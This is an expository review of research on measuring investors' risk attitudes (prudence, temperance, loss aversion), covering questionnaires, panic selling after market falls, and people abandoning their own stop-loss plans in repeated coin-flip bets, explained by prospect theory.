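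Prudence is the preference for facing a risk when one is well off rather than badly off. Suppose a coin flip decides whether you get €50 or €100, and you must choose one of the two outcomes in which to also face a gamble that adds or subtracts €20. If you add the gamble to the €50, the four equally likely results are €30, €70, €100 and €100. If you add it to the €100, they are €50, €50, €80 and €120. Both options have an average of €75 and the same variance, but a prudent person chooses the second because only the first can leave her with €30. In theory, such a person also saves more when her future income becomes less certain.

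Temperance is the preference for keeping independent risks apart. Suppose you have €100 and must attach two independent gambles to a coin toss. Each gamble adds or subtracts €20 with equal probability. If you attach one to heads and the other to tails, you end up with €80 or €120. If you attach both to heads, you have a three-in-four chance of ending up with €100, a one-in-eight chance of €60 and a one-in-eight chance of €140. The average and variance are again the same. Temperate people keep the gambles apart to avoid the rare large loss, even though they also give up the rare large gain.

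Risk aversion depends on the second derivative of the utility function, prudence on the third and temperance on the fourth. The usual utility formula has a single parameter, r, which determines all three. At wealth x, risk aversion is r/x, prudence is r(r + 1)/x² and temperance is r(r + 1)(r + 2)/x³, so the formula implies that anyone with r above 0 is also prudent and temperate. A researcher who reports only r can't find out whether the three attitudes differ.

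In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) measured risk aversion, prudence and temperance separately in 658 pupils at four German schools, nearly all aged 10 to 18. Each pupil made 18 choices between a sure amount and a lottery with even odds. The first lottery paid 0 or 140 taler, an experimental currency that the researchers exchanged for euros. Three choices narrowed down the sure amount that a pupil valued as highly as the lottery. If that amount was 60, one of the next lotteries paid 0 or 60 and another paid 60 or 140. The researchers used the answers as points on each pupil's utility curve and fitted a smooth curve through them without assuming the usual formula. By their estimates, 70% of the pupils were risk-averse, 67% prudent and 57% temperate.

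Pupils who were more prudent reported engaging less in unhealthy and addictive behaviour. Smartphone addiction was 0.16 standard deviations lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in prudence. Risk aversion was unrelated to smartphone addiction, saving, risky investments and insurance. A researcher who measured only risk aversion would have concluded that risk attitudes are unrelated to these behaviours.

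The pupils also answered the general 0-to-10 question. Their ratings correlated at −0.27 with a simple measure of risk aversion and equally strongly with a simple measure of prudence. When Schneider and Sutter considered all three attitudes together, the partial correlations with the rating were −0.44 for risk aversion, −0.20 for prudence and −0.09 for temperance. They conclude that ratings often predict behaviour because they also capture prudence and temperance.

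This may well be true for health, but it explains less about investing. Pupils who rated themselves one standard deviation more willing to take risks scored 0.135 of a standard deviation higher on risky investment. The corresponding difference for temperance was only 0.032, and prudence was not significantly linked to risky investment. Most pupils also have little to invest, so "risky investment" included betting money they had set aside for a present. Since pupils reported their own behaviour, a habit of describing themselves as daring could have affected both their self-rating and the behaviour they reported.

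Prudence and temperance also can't explain most of the gap between ratings and choices, because they overlap too much with risk aversion. Among the pupils, risk aversion correlated at 0.56 with prudence and at 0.87 with temperance. By a rough calculation from these results, a score that combined the three attitudes in the proportions that best match the ratings would correlate with risk aversion at about 0.9. If ratings captured only this combination, the Dutch correlations should have risen to around 0.9 after correction, but the highest was 0.39.

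### How much of the gap is noise

In the Dutch data, the general self-rating and the Holt–Laury type of list correlated at 0.23 before correction and 0.39 after it. The attenuation formula splits the observed figure into two factors:

0.23 = 0.39 × 0.59.

If the two measures captured exactly the same thing, noise alone would reduce their correlation from 1 to 0.59. Without noise, the correlation would still be only 0.39 because of the difference in what they measure. Noise therefore explains a substantial part of the weak correlation, but less than this difference does.

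The correction could be too small, because confusion or habit may have made the lottery choices look more reliable than they were. If the list's true reliability is only 0.25, the average for tasks in the meta-analysis, and the rating's is 0.7, the corrected correlation rises to 0.55, which still leaves about 70% of the variation unshared. Noise could explain the whole gap only if the list's reliability were below 0.08, which would mean that more than 90% of the variation in people's choices was error.

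Repeating a task therefore helps only up to a point. If a single try has a reliability of 0.25, the average of seven tries has a reliability of 0.70, as long as the errors are independent. In *External Validity of Risk Elicitation*, Crosetto describes a test of this idea. People do four tasks and answer two questionnaires on seven occasions, and keep a 14-day diary of the risks they take. He expects the tasks to become much better predictors of everyday behaviour. The Dutch results suggest a smaller improvement. If the true correlation is 0.39, an adviser who had each client complete the lottery list seven times and averaged the results would find a correlation of only about 0.27 with the clients' self-ratings.

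## Do investor questionnaires predict choices in lab tasks and reactions to a fall?

Advisers are more likely to give clients a questionnaire than a lottery list. Findings about single ratings and single lotteries may not apply to a questionnaire that combines several kinds of question. Advisers also want to know whether a client will sell when prices fall, which no lottery can measure.

### A client form compared with paid tasks

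Engle-Warnick and colleagues tested the seven-item Canadian form on 204 heads of household aged 30 to 50, with incomes between $45,000 and $120,000. They recruited roughly equal numbers of investors and non-investors. Participants did several tasks online and then filled in the form. One randomly chosen decision from the tasks counted for payment, and participants earned $58 on average.

Based on the most common answer to each item, the typical client called herself conservative but willing to accept a small amount of risk, usually worried more about losses than gains, and could tolerate losing 10% in a year. Yet she would hold an investment that had just lost more than 30% in three months. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a client may find a loss intolerable and still think that selling would make it permanent. But an adviser who takes "hold" to mean that the client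 can bear a 30% loss is ignoring the answer she gave three items earlier.

All seven answers were positively correlated. The researchers had sorted the items into four about risk and three about losses, but the two most strongly correlated items (0.68) came from different groups. One was the loss a client could tolerate on $10,000, and the other was the client's choice among four $10,000 investments with stated gains and losses. Both items list losses in dollars, so clients may have matched the figures. The answer to the decline question had correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 with the other six, and the strongest was with the client's goal. Clients who wanted growth were more likely to say they would hold or buy.

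Results from the paid tasks were much more weakly correlated with one another. Four of the tasks measured risk aversion, prudence, temperance and ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of unknown odds. In the ambiguity task, players could give up $1 to swap unknown odds for even ones. No two of these measures correlated above 0.11, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The measures are supposed to capture different attitudes, so some disagreement isn't a flaw. But Schneider and Sutter found much stronger correlations in their study of German pupils, perhaps partly because they derived risk aversion, prudence and temperance from the same fitted curve.

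Even so, the tasks helped to explain answers on the form, and the decline question was the only item that all four tasks helped to explain. In the risk task, participants made five choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Each additional safe choice lowered the odds of a bolder answer to the decline question (the chance of giving one divided by the chance of not giving one) by about 19%. Participants who always chose the safer lottery therefore had about a third of the odds of those who never did. Temperate people and those who disliked unknown probabilities also leaned towards selling. Prudent people leaned towards holding or buying, which the researchers don't explain.

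There is some evidence that people's answers to the decline question are related to their choices. Of the 28 possible links between the seven items and four tasks, ten were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. Two of the three items about losses also had links to the tasks, so Engle-Warnick and colleagues conclude that these items mostly capture general attitudes to risk. Of the four risk items, only the question about ten years of charted returns had answers that no task helped to explain.

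### A loss-aversion game that found little loss aversion

The researchers also used the investment game to test whether the form captures loss aversion. Participants played two versions. In one, they made a decision before each of the nine rounds. In the other, they made three decisions, each of which applied to three rounds. Myopic loss aversion should make people invest less in the nine-decision version, where they review their results more often. The researchers used the difference between what each person invested in the two versions as a measure of that person's loss aversion.

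None of the seven questions on the form predicted this difference. The question about a decline had the largest estimated effect, but the effect was reversed when players didn't know the odds, as one would expect from chance.

However, the game hardly produced the behaviour it was supposed to measure, so it may not be able to show whether the form predicts differences in loss aversion. Participants invested 52.0% on average when they decided every round and 52.5% when they decided every third round. In the last three rounds the averages were 51.0% and 53.9%, a wider gap but still not significant at the 5% level.

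Measuring loss aversion as a difference between two scores makes this worse. If both scores have the same reliability and the same spread, then

reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation),

where the correlation is that between the two scores. Suppose each version of the game has a reliability of 0.5 and people's investments in the two versions correlate at 0.4. The difference then has a reliability of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Subtracting removes most of what is stable about a person and keeps the noise from both versions.

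Even if the game had worked, it would have provided little evidence on the decline question. Every round started with a new $3, so a player who lost her stake had nothing left to hold or sell. None of the 204 participants had to decide what to do with a portfolio that had fallen by 30%.

### A bank's profile and a simulated portfolio

A simulated market is closer to what an adviser cares about. In *Personality traits and investor profile analysis*, De Bortoli, da Costa and colleagues (2019) compared choices in one with answers to the questionnaire that Bank of Brazil uses to classify its clients. The 124 participants, students of economics and electrical engineering, answered the bank's eight questions and then managed a portfolio over 18 half-year periods. The returns were the actual returns of the bank's funds from 2006 to 2014, but participants did not know the dates. They could choose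 among a deposit account, four funds of increasing risk and a fund that held only shares in the company Vale.

The researchers scored these assets from 0 for the deposit account to 5 for the Vale fund. They averaged the scores of each student's holdings over the last three periods in which the student had traded. An average of 2 or less counted as cautious and an average above 4 as daring, so only students who owned some of the Vale fund could count as daring.

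| Profile | Bank questionnaire | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35.7% | 8.9% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| Daring | 11.7% | 36.3% |

The students looked much bolder in the simulation than in their investor profiles. They had no money at stake, which may have encouraged them to gamble. The cut-offs are also arbitrary, since the bank chose one set and the researchers chose the other. Brazilian investor profiles reflect a person's finances, experience and time horizon as well as tolerance for risk. Most of the students were under 25, so some may have been classed as cautious because they had little money or experience. In the simulation, everyone managed imaginary money, so their ability to bear losses didn't matter.

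The questionnaire was better at predicting which students would take more risk than others than at predicting how much risk they would take. Students with higher scores were significantly more likely to end up in a group that took more risk in the simulation. This is good evidence of the link's direction, but its size is uncertain because the estimate grew more than eightfold when the researchers added a reasoning test, personality and other measures to the analysis.

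De Bortoli and colleagues seem unsure what to make of this. They accept their hypothesis that the bank's classification is "not decisive" for a person's real risk profile, but conclude a page later that it is appropriate for understanding that profile. Both statements are defensible if the first is about the level of risk a person will take and the second is about how people rank relative to each other. A bank that uses the score to choose a portfolio needs the level to be right as well as the ranking.

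The simulated period includes the crash of 2008, so the students probably had to decide whether to sell after a fall. The researchers analysed only the riskiness of the final portfolios, not how the students reacted during the simulation.

### Specific questions and vague ones

Bachmann, Hens and Stössel (2017), in *Which measures predict risk taking in a multi-stage controlled investment decision process?*, tested how well several questions on a form predicted the risks 320 Germans took. Participants made the same decision six times, dividing a sum worth €10 between a safe asset that returned 2% and a risky one with an average return of 7% and a standard deviation of 16%. They knew nothing about the risky asset at first, but before later decisions they could read a description of its returns, answered questions about themselves, drew sample returns on a computer, took a three-day break and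 finally saw how their earlier choices had turned out.

In four of the questions, people rated their willingness to take risks in general, with money, with money at present and with money in the past. Three others concerned losses, and one of these was nearly identical to the Canadian item on whether gains or losses worry the client more. In another, people rated how much they agreed that they would risk a sum of money for an even chance of gaining the same amount. The last was an unpaid list of choices between the safe 2% and a risky asset that would either gain 50% or lose a stated percentage, which rose from 8% to 50% down the list.

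The list gives a value for loss aversion if we assume that utility is otherwise linear. Let λ be the weight a person gives to losses relative to gains, and L the possible loss in percent. She is indifferent between the two assets when

0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × λ × L = 2, so λ = 46/L.

Someone who accepts a possible loss of 22% but refuses one of 29% therefore has a λ between 1.6 and 2.1.

The researchers looked for the most useful questions by repeatedly dropping the weakest predictor and checking the remaining ones on people whose data they had not used to fit the model. The list and the question about risking an equal amount were useful for all six decisions. The general self-rating was useful for only one, and the three financial self-ratings were useful for none. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the best predictor of risk-taking and that self-assessed risk tolerance is unsuitable.

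The question about risking an equal amount is also a self-report, answered on the same seven-point scale as the others, so these results don't count against self-reports in general. It may have predicted better because it was more specific. The Canadian-style question on gains and losses was as vague as the self-ratings and, like them, predicted nothing, even though it was about losses.

The successful questions may not measure loss aversion, because a concave utility function can produce the same answers. On the list, a player with logarithmic utility over the amount invested and no loss aversion accepts a possible loss of 29% but not one of 36%, which the formula would convert to a λ between 1.3 and 1.6. The list also closely resembles the decision it predicted, since both involve a safe 2% and a risky alternative. Charness and colleagues also found that tasks were better at predicting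 decisions they resembled.

The self-ratings were also of some use. All four were closely related to the two successful loss questions, and the rating of financial risk tolerance reflected what the questions had in common more closely than any other question did. When the researchers combined the questions into one score, people who scored one standard deviation higher put about 9 to 11 percentage points more into the risky asset at every stage. A procedure that drops weak predictors keeps the best of several similar questions and discards the rest, even if those would have predicted quite well on their own.

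Advisers would do better to ask about particular gains and losses than about attitudes in general. Participants were not paid for their answers to any of the questions, but some of the answers predicted decisions that earned them money.

### Who says they would sell after a 20% fall

Choosing a risky portfolio and keeping it through a crash may require different qualities. Some researchers therefore distinguish risk tolerance from risk composure, the tendency to behave consistently when facing losses. An investor with high tolerance and low composure would buy stocks readily and sell them at the first crash.

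In *When it comes to the crunch*, Brooks and Williams (2022) looked for signs of this in an online survey of 610 people in the United Kingdom. They measured risk tolerance with a 15-item questionnaire that British advisers have used with more than a million clients. One of the two researchers works for the company that supplies the questionnaire, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

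Respondents saw a headline about a market crash and a graph showing a 20% fall in their imaginary shares. They could take out some or all of their money, invest more, stay invested, seek advice at once, or wait a few days before seeking advice. They then answered a second version without the two options for seeking advice, in which an adviser had already suggested staying invested. The researchers counted anyone who took out any money as a seller.

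In the first version 14% would sell, and in the second 26%. The different options explain the increase. In the first version, 49% chose to contact an adviser, immediately or later, and without that option some of them decided to sell. If we leave out everyone who wanted advice, about 27% would sell in the first version (85 of roughly 311), almost the same as in the second. So there is no sign in the survey that advice to hold makes people sell, but we can't conclude that advice has no effect, since people who want advice may differ from those who don't.

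An adviser should be careful with any question about a decline that doesn't include asking for help as an answer. Half of these respondents would have called someone, but on the Canadian form they would have had to choose another answer.

Brooks and Williams then tried to predict who would sell. They started with four characteristics and added more in three steps. The table shows the number of analyses in which each characteristic was significant at the 5% level. Those added later were tested in fewer analyses.

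| Characteristic | No advice given | Adviser suggests holding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Confidence in managing money | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Sold in an earlier market fall | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Answered after the real crash of 2020 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Extraversion | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Strong negative feelings in the past week | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Strong positive feelings in the past week | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

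Extraverts and people who felt confident about managing their money (financial self-efficacy) were less likely to say they would sell. People who had sold in a fall before were more likely to say they would do so again, but this result depends on only 27 of the 610 participants. People with strong feelings, whether positive or negative, were also more likely to say they would sell. Brooks and Williams had expected good moods to make selling less likely, and suggest that happy people may sell to protect their mood.

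The last analysis is the least trustworthy, since it uses 46 predictors to explain the answers of 85 sellers in one version and 158 in the other. One sign of trouble is that neuroticism was associated with selling when analysed on its own, but with staying invested when all the other predictors were included.

When Brooks and Williams used risk tolerance as the only predictor, it was related to selling in the version with advice. An estimated 32% of people with a tolerance score of 3 out of 10 would sell, compared with 17% of people with a score of 8, a difference that an adviser would find useful. When they added financial confidence, resilience and past selling, the estimated effect shrank by about a quarter and was no longer significant. The survey therefore shows that risk tolerance adds little to the information from the other questions, not that it is irrelevant. In the version without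 advice, risk tolerance was hardly related to selling even as the only predictor.

Two-thirds of respondents happened to answer after the stock market crash of February 2020, and they were about 9 percentage points more likely than those who answered before it to say they would sell in the version with advice. This fits the view that attitudes depend on the market, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The gap was smaller and no longer significant once the researchers controlled for age, wealth, occupation and other characteristics.

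The survey's main limitation is that participants ticked a box to say how they would react to an imaginary loss, although the abstract refers to "actual portfolio losses". Because the survey compares one self-report with another, its conclusion that risk questionnaires fail "when it matters" goes beyond the evidence. Financial confidence may predict what people do in a crash, or only how confidently they describe what they would do.

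The weak correlation between risk tolerance and reactions to a fall is surprising because both were self-reported. It was only about 0.1 in the version with advice, whereas the Canadian clients' descriptions of themselves correlated with their answers about a decline at 0.40. The difference may be partly because Brooks and Williams reduced the answers to selling or not selling, while the Canadian researchers kept all four options, from selling everything to buying more.

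Small changes to the imagined situation also affect whether people sell after a fall. In *Nudging against panic selling*, Zokaei Ashtiani, Rieger and Stutz (2021) asked 219 students in Trier to invest an imaginary €10,000 for 30 years. Some chose which regions of the world to invest in, while others imagined that a bank adviser had put the portfolio together. All then learned that their shares had lost 20% after one year. Students who had chosen the regions themselves were significantly less likely to sell, and this difference was at least as large as the one between experienced and inexperienced investors.

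The standard decline question doesn't mention who picked the investment. A client who imagines stocks she chose herself may therefore say she would hold, but later sell a fund her adviser chose. The students in Trier had to say whether they would increase or decrease their investment in shares. They had no separate option to leave it unchanged, although they could decrease it by zero.

### Reactions to bad results

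The German experiment comes closest to showing how people react to real losses. Before the sixth decision, participants saw the returns on their previous five. Those whose average return was zero or negative cut the share they put into the risky asset by 18 percentage points on average, and 89% of them changed their decision. Those with a positive average return raised it by about 1 point.

The asset's odds had not changed, participants knew them, and gains and losses did not carry over from one decision to the next. The people who cut back were therefore reacting to their results rather than to new information about the investment, although they may have come to trust the asset's description less.

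The group that cut back was very small. Bachmann and colleagues don't give its size, but the averages imply that about 18 of the 320 participants had done so badly. The amounts were small too, and according to the paper, pay depended on one of five decisions, so the decision after the bad news may not have counted. Participants also didn't say in advance how they would react to a loss. The experiment shows that bad results can make people more cautious, but not whether a questionnaire can identify those people.

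After the bad news, people with higher scores on the combined questions still held more of the risky asset than people with lower scores, and the gap was about as large as before. An adviser could therefore correctly predict which of two clients will hold more after a loss but still misjudge how much either will hold.

### What a broker's records show

Records of actual sales avoid the problem of imaginary losses. Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, examined 298,556 households with accounts at one of the largest American brokers from 2003 to 2015. They count a panic sale when a household meets two conditions in the same month:

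1. The value of its portfolio falls by at least 90%.
2. Its sales, minus its purchases, come to at least 50% of what the portfolio was worth a month earlier.

The portfolio means risky assets only, since selling stocks for cash would not reduce the value of a portfolio that included cash. A household that starts with $100,000 in risky assets must end the month with $10,000 or less, after net sales of at least $50,000. The paper's abstract instead gives the second condition as half of the decline, which would require sales of only $45,000 in this example.

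Both conditions are necessary. Without the condition on sales, a portfolio that lost its value only because prices fell would count. The condition on the fall in value lets the researchers set a modest threshold for sales, which they need because prices can fall before the investor acts. If the $100,000 shrinks to $75,000 and she then sells everything, her sales come to only 75% of the original value.

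By this definition, 9.0% of the households made at least one panic sale in 13 years, and four in five of those made only one. In a typical month, about 0.1% of active households made one. The share was highest in October 2008, at 0.31% (710 of 229,703). Judging by the records, at most about 1.3% of households made a panic sale between September 2008 and March 2009.

That is far below the 14% or 26% who told Brooks and Williams they would sell, but the figures aren't comparable. Survey respondents counted as sellers if they said they would take out any money, whereas a household that sold half its stocks after a crash would not count as a panic seller. The brokerage sample also includes only households that still had an account open at the end of 2015. Anyone who sold everything in 2008 and closed the account for good is missing, so the true rate was probably higher.

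The definition is also too broad, because it doesn't require panic. A family that sells its stocks to buy a house meets both conditions, even in a rising market. Such sales probably explain much of the steady 0.1% a month. The increase during crashes is better evidence of fear, but it also includes people who sold because they had lost their jobs.

Selling wasn't always a mistake either. The researchers estimate that a typical household that sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for 15 months avoided a further loss of 17%. Households that stayed out for more than about 34 months missed the recovery, and after 31% of panic sales, the household had not returned to the market by the end of 2015. An adviser who treats "hold" as the right answer to a question about a market decline assumes that prices will recover before the client needs the money.

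### Confident investors and panic sales

Elkind and colleagues can't test whether investors' answers about risk tolerance predict panic sales, because the broker's files don't include such answers. The files do include investors' reports of their investment experience and knowledge from the application form. About 16% of investors who called their knowledge excellent were in households that later made a panic sale, compared with 9% of those who called it limited.

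We would expect the reverse from Brooks and Williams, who found that people who felt confident about managing money were less likely to say they would sell. Confidence in managing a household budget isn't the same as knowledge of investing, and the two studies cover different countries and kinds of selling. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that what predicts a calm answer also predicts calm behaviour.

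The investors who called themselves experts may not have panicked. Households that day-traded or held a large share of their portfolio in options were also more likely to make panic sales. People who trade this actively may often leave the market deliberately, and the definition of a panic sale covers planned exits as well as those made out of fear.

The researchers also trained a neural network to predict panic sales a month ahead from a household's characteristics, its trading history and recent market conditions. It correctly flagged 69.5% of panic sales and correctly cleared 81.5% of the other cases. This sounds impressive, but panic sales made up only 0.131% of the cases, so the share of flagged cases that were real is

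(0.695 × 0.00131) / (0.695 × 0.00131 + 0.185 × 0.99869) = 0.005.

An adviser who phoned every client the network flagged would reach about one future panic seller per 200 calls, compared with about one per 760 without the network. Very few clients sell nearly everything in a given month, so even a questionnaire as accurate as the network would mostly flag clients who would not panic sell.

### The missing comparison

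None of the studies described here asked people how they would react to a fall and then put the same people through a paid simulated crash. Existing methods could be combined to do this. Participants could answer the question about a 30% fall, build a portfolio in a simulated market like the one based on Spanish prices, and then watch it lose 30%, with their pay depending on its final value. They should also give forecasts before and after the fall, so that researchers don't mistake a change in beliefs for a reduced willingness to take risks.

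The experiment would have to compare each participant's answer with what that participant later did, as well as comparing the overall numbers. Suppose 15% of participants say they would sell and 27% do. People would have overestimated their composure, but an adviser could allow for this if those who said they would sell were still the most likely to do so. She would have to stop using the question if they sold no more often than everyone else.

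A small sample could not settle whether people who say they would sell are more likely to do so. If 40% of them sold, compared with 25% of the other participants, an experiment would need about 630 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is three times as many as filled in the Canadian form and five times as many as managed the Brazilian portfolios.

Losing a few euros of an experimenter's money would be less frightening than losing a pension, so holding an investment through a fall may be easier in a paid simulation than in real life. Experiments on binding and non-binding selling plans come closer to the missing comparison because they record both what each person intended to do and what that person then did.

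## Do people follow their own plans for when to sell?

An investor may plan to hold her stocks through a fall and then sell in a panic, which is the mistake advisers worry about, or plan to sell after a small loss and then hold on, hoping the price will recover. To tell these mistakes apart, researchers need to know what she intended before prices moved. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found such plans in an online broker's records, then ran experiments in which plans and later choices both affected people's pay. Their 2023 working paper of the same name gives the details.

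A loss-exit plan is to stop after a small loss and continue after gains. Gain-exit behaviour is the opposite pattern, in which people stop early after gains and continue after losses.

### Traders who had to set limits

The broker's records cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries from June 2013 to August 2015. Most of their trades were bets on exchange rates. The typical position lasted 3.6 hours and used leverage of 100 to 1, so a 1% move against the trader cost her everything she had put in.

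Whenever a trader opened a position, she had to enter a loss limit and a gain limit. The position closed automatically if the price reached either one. Until then, she could move the limits or close the position herself, and the broker recorded each change.

Some 46% of traders most often chose a loss-exit plan, which sets the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit. Another 32% most often did the reverse, and 22% most often kept the broker's default of equal distances. Loss-exit plans have a smaller lead if we count positions instead of traders, at 39% against 34%.

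Traders' later actions leaned the opposite way from their initial plans, and more clearly. When a position was losing money, they most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was making money, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. This was also true of positions that had started with a loss-exit plan. Measured against the trader's own money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than the loss limit, but by closing, the loss limit was 5.5 points larger than the gain limit.

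Economists call this tendency to sell winners too early and hold losers too long the disposition effect, and have usually measured its cost in lost returns. The broker's records show that many of these traders also departed from their own plans. Fewer than 40% of positions closed at a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

We can't tell from the records how seriously traders took their limits. They had to type in two numbers and knew they could change them later. Some may also have changed their forecasts as the price moved, which would be a good reason to change a plan. That reason didn't apply in the experiments, where the odds were known and never changed.

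### Up to 26 coin flips

Heimer and colleagues ran eight experiments with 2,621 participants in total. In the main one, 295 people recruited online could bet 50 cents on a fair coin flip that would either double the money or lose it. They knew the odds and saw ten practice draws first. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three treatments:

- **One-shot:** Participants decided whether to bet on a single flip.
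- **Sequential:** Participants received $13 and could bet on up to 26 flips. They saw each result before deciding whether to continue, and could not return once they had stopped.
- **Binding plan:** Participants had the same $13 and 26 flips, but first named the total gain and the total loss at which they would stop. They then decided whether to start, and the computer stopped them when they reached either limit.

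An earlier version with 10-cent bets and 940 participants added a non-binding plan. When participants reached a limit under this plan, the computer told them and let them choose whether to continue. The table shows the share of people who accepted the first bet.

| Treatment | 50-cent bets | 10-cent bets |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 61% | 68% |
| Sequential | 82% | 85% |
| Binding plan | 95% | 94% |
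| Non-binding plan | not tested | 93% |

A series of fair flips has an average result of zero whatever the plan, so someone with a concave utility function should refuse the bet in every treatment. Yet people were much more willing to bet when they could keep betting afterwards. Telling one group that their limits could not raise their average earnings made no difference, so this greater willingness doesn't seem to come from a mistaken belief in a winning system.

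In the main experiment, 85% of the binding plans were loss-exit and 7% were gain-exit. The average gain limit was $7.88 and the average loss limit was $4.06. Within each person's plan, the gain limit was on average 3.4 times the loss limit, a larger imbalance than those two averages suggest. Loss-exit plans were the most common in every experiment that asked for limits, although their share was only 63% in one.

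People in the sequential treatment who lost the first flip were 19 percentage points more likely to bet again than those who won it. Under the binding plans, people would have been 3 points less likely to bet again after a loss than after a win, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was small partly because a loss limit of $4 allows eight losses in a row, so most planners would have continued after one loss.

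Among people who started betting, 48% of the sequential group finished ahead and 36% behind. Following the plans would have left 40% ahead and 49% behind on average, but with larger wins and smaller losses.

Only 81 people started betting in the sequential treatment, so the 19-point difference is imprecise. The difference was similar, at 20 points, in the larger experiment with 10-cent bets. When the researchers changed the instructions so that people would not feel they were playing with someone else's money, the difference fell to 11 points and could have been due to chance. The reversal of the plans is therefore well supported, but its size depends on how the experimenter presents the bet.

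One group made binding plans and another chose flip by flip, so this part of the research compares groups rather than individuals. The groups would have differed from the start if the sequential treatment had mainly put off people who would have made loss-exit plans. To check this, the researchers assumed that everyone who refused to start was such a person, and removed the same number of loss-exit planners from the other group. The two groups' results still differed significantly.

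Random wavering can't explain the reversal either. If people had stopped at random out of boredom, winners and losers would have been equally likely to continue.

### How a plan can change a fair bet

The economist Nicholas Barberis predicted this pattern in *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012). His explanation relies on skew, which describes whether the long tail of possible results is on the side of gains or losses. A lottery ticket has positive skew because it offers a small chance of a large win. Owning a house without fire insurance has negative skew because a fire is unlikely but would cause a large loss.

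A game of up to three fair coin flips shows how a plan creates skew. Each flip adds 1 to a player's total or subtracts 1 from it. One player stops as soon as her total reaches −1, and another stops as soon as his reaches +1.

| Plan | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first total of −1 | 0 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Stop at the first total of +1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 0 |

The first player ends at −1 if she loses the first flip (a chance of 1/2) or wins once and then loses twice (1/8). She ends at +3 if she wins all three flips (1/8), and at +1 otherwise (1/4). Her average result is −5/8 + 1/4 + 3/8 = 0, and the variance is 5/8 + 1/4 + 9/8 = 2. The second player's plan reverses the gains and losses, so it has the same average and variance. The plans differ only in skew, with the first giving a small chance of a large gain and the second a small chance of a large loss.

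A prudent person, in the economic sense, would prefer the first plan to the second because it avoids the rare loss of 3. But if she is also risk-averse, she would turn down the bet, so prudence can't explain why so many people accepted it.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, can explain it. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point and are loss-averse. They also become less sensitive as amounts grow, so a loss of 2 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 1. Finally, they act as if small chances of extreme results were larger than they are, which economists call probability weighting. Tversky and Kahneman's formula turns a probability p into a weight:

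w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

With their estimate of δ = 0.61 for gains, the 1/8 chance of winning 3 gets a weight of 0.21 instead of 0.125. The 1/4 chance of winning 1 gets a weight of 0.15, which is the weight of winning at least 1 (0.36) minus the weight of winning 3 (0.21). With their estimate of δ = 0.69 for losses, the 5/8 chance of losing 1 gets a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.625. So this player gives too much weight to the large win and too little to the more likely small outcomes.

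In the same theory, a gain of x is worth x^0.88, and a loss is worth λ times as much with a minus sign, where λ measures loss aversion. The value of the whole plan is

0.21 × 3^0.88 + 0.15 × 1 − 0.53 × λ = 0.70 − 0.53λ.

A single flip is worth 0.42 − 0.45λ. A player with mild loss aversion, say λ = 1.2, values a single flip at −0.12 and the loss-exit plan at about +0.05, so she refuses one flip on its own but accepts the same flip as the start of the plan.

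Three flips would not persuade someone with λ = 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's published estimate for the typical person. Such a person needs the chance of a much larger win to make up for the likely loss. Barberis calculated that this requires at least 26 flips, which is why Heimer and colleagues chose that number.

They also tested directly whether people like positive skew. They offered 148 people a choice between $3 for sure and two lotteries with the same average and variance. The first paid $6 with a 40% chance and otherwise $1, and the second paid $5 with a 60% chance and otherwise nothing. About 76% chose a lottery, and 77% of those chose the first, which has positive skew. This supports the explanation, although the second lottery was also the only option that could pay nothing.

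### Why the player changes her mind

Suppose the player with λ = 1.2 starts with the loss-exit plan and loses the first flip. According to her plan, she should now stop and accept a loss worth −1.20 to her. If she flips once more and then stops, she will end with either 0 or −2 at even odds. That is worth

−1.2 × 0.45 × 2^0.88 = −1.00,

so she flips again. An even chance of escaping the loss appeals to her more than a further loss of the same size frightens her. If she loses again, a similar calculation tells her to take the last flip as well. If she gets back to zero, she stops, because a single flip on its own is no longer attractive.

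Suppose she wins the first flip. Stopping gives her a gain worth 1. The large win of 3 is no longer a remote possibility, so she overweights it less, and even the best way of continuing is worth only 0.89. She therefore stops, although she had planned to continue.

She therefore ends at +1 half the time, at 0 a quarter of the time, and at −1 and −3 an eighth of the time each. These outcomes together are worth −0.31 by the standards she held before the first flip, which is worse than not playing. Someone who foresaw her own behaviour would refuse to start unless something forced her to follow the plan.

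Her preferences in this example, given by λ and δ, stay the same throughout, and only her position in the game changes. An adviser who saw her stop after a gain and continue after a loss might conclude that her risk tolerance had risen with her losses, even though the same preferences produced both choices. A fixed trait can therefore produce choices that depend on recent results, which blurs the distinction between the trait view and the situational view.

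Heimer and colleagues compared this theory with several others. Impatience, which economists often use to explain broken plans, would not lead people to start a series of fair bets. Probability weighting can make people abandon a plan, but if gains and losses are not treated separately, they do so in nearly the same way after a win as after a loss.

However, prospect theory has trouble with longer games. Ebert and Strack (2015) showed that if enough strategies are always available, the theory predicts that a player who doesn't foresee her own changes of mind will never stop. She can always think of a new plan with a small further loss and a large possible gain. They call such predictions unrealistic.

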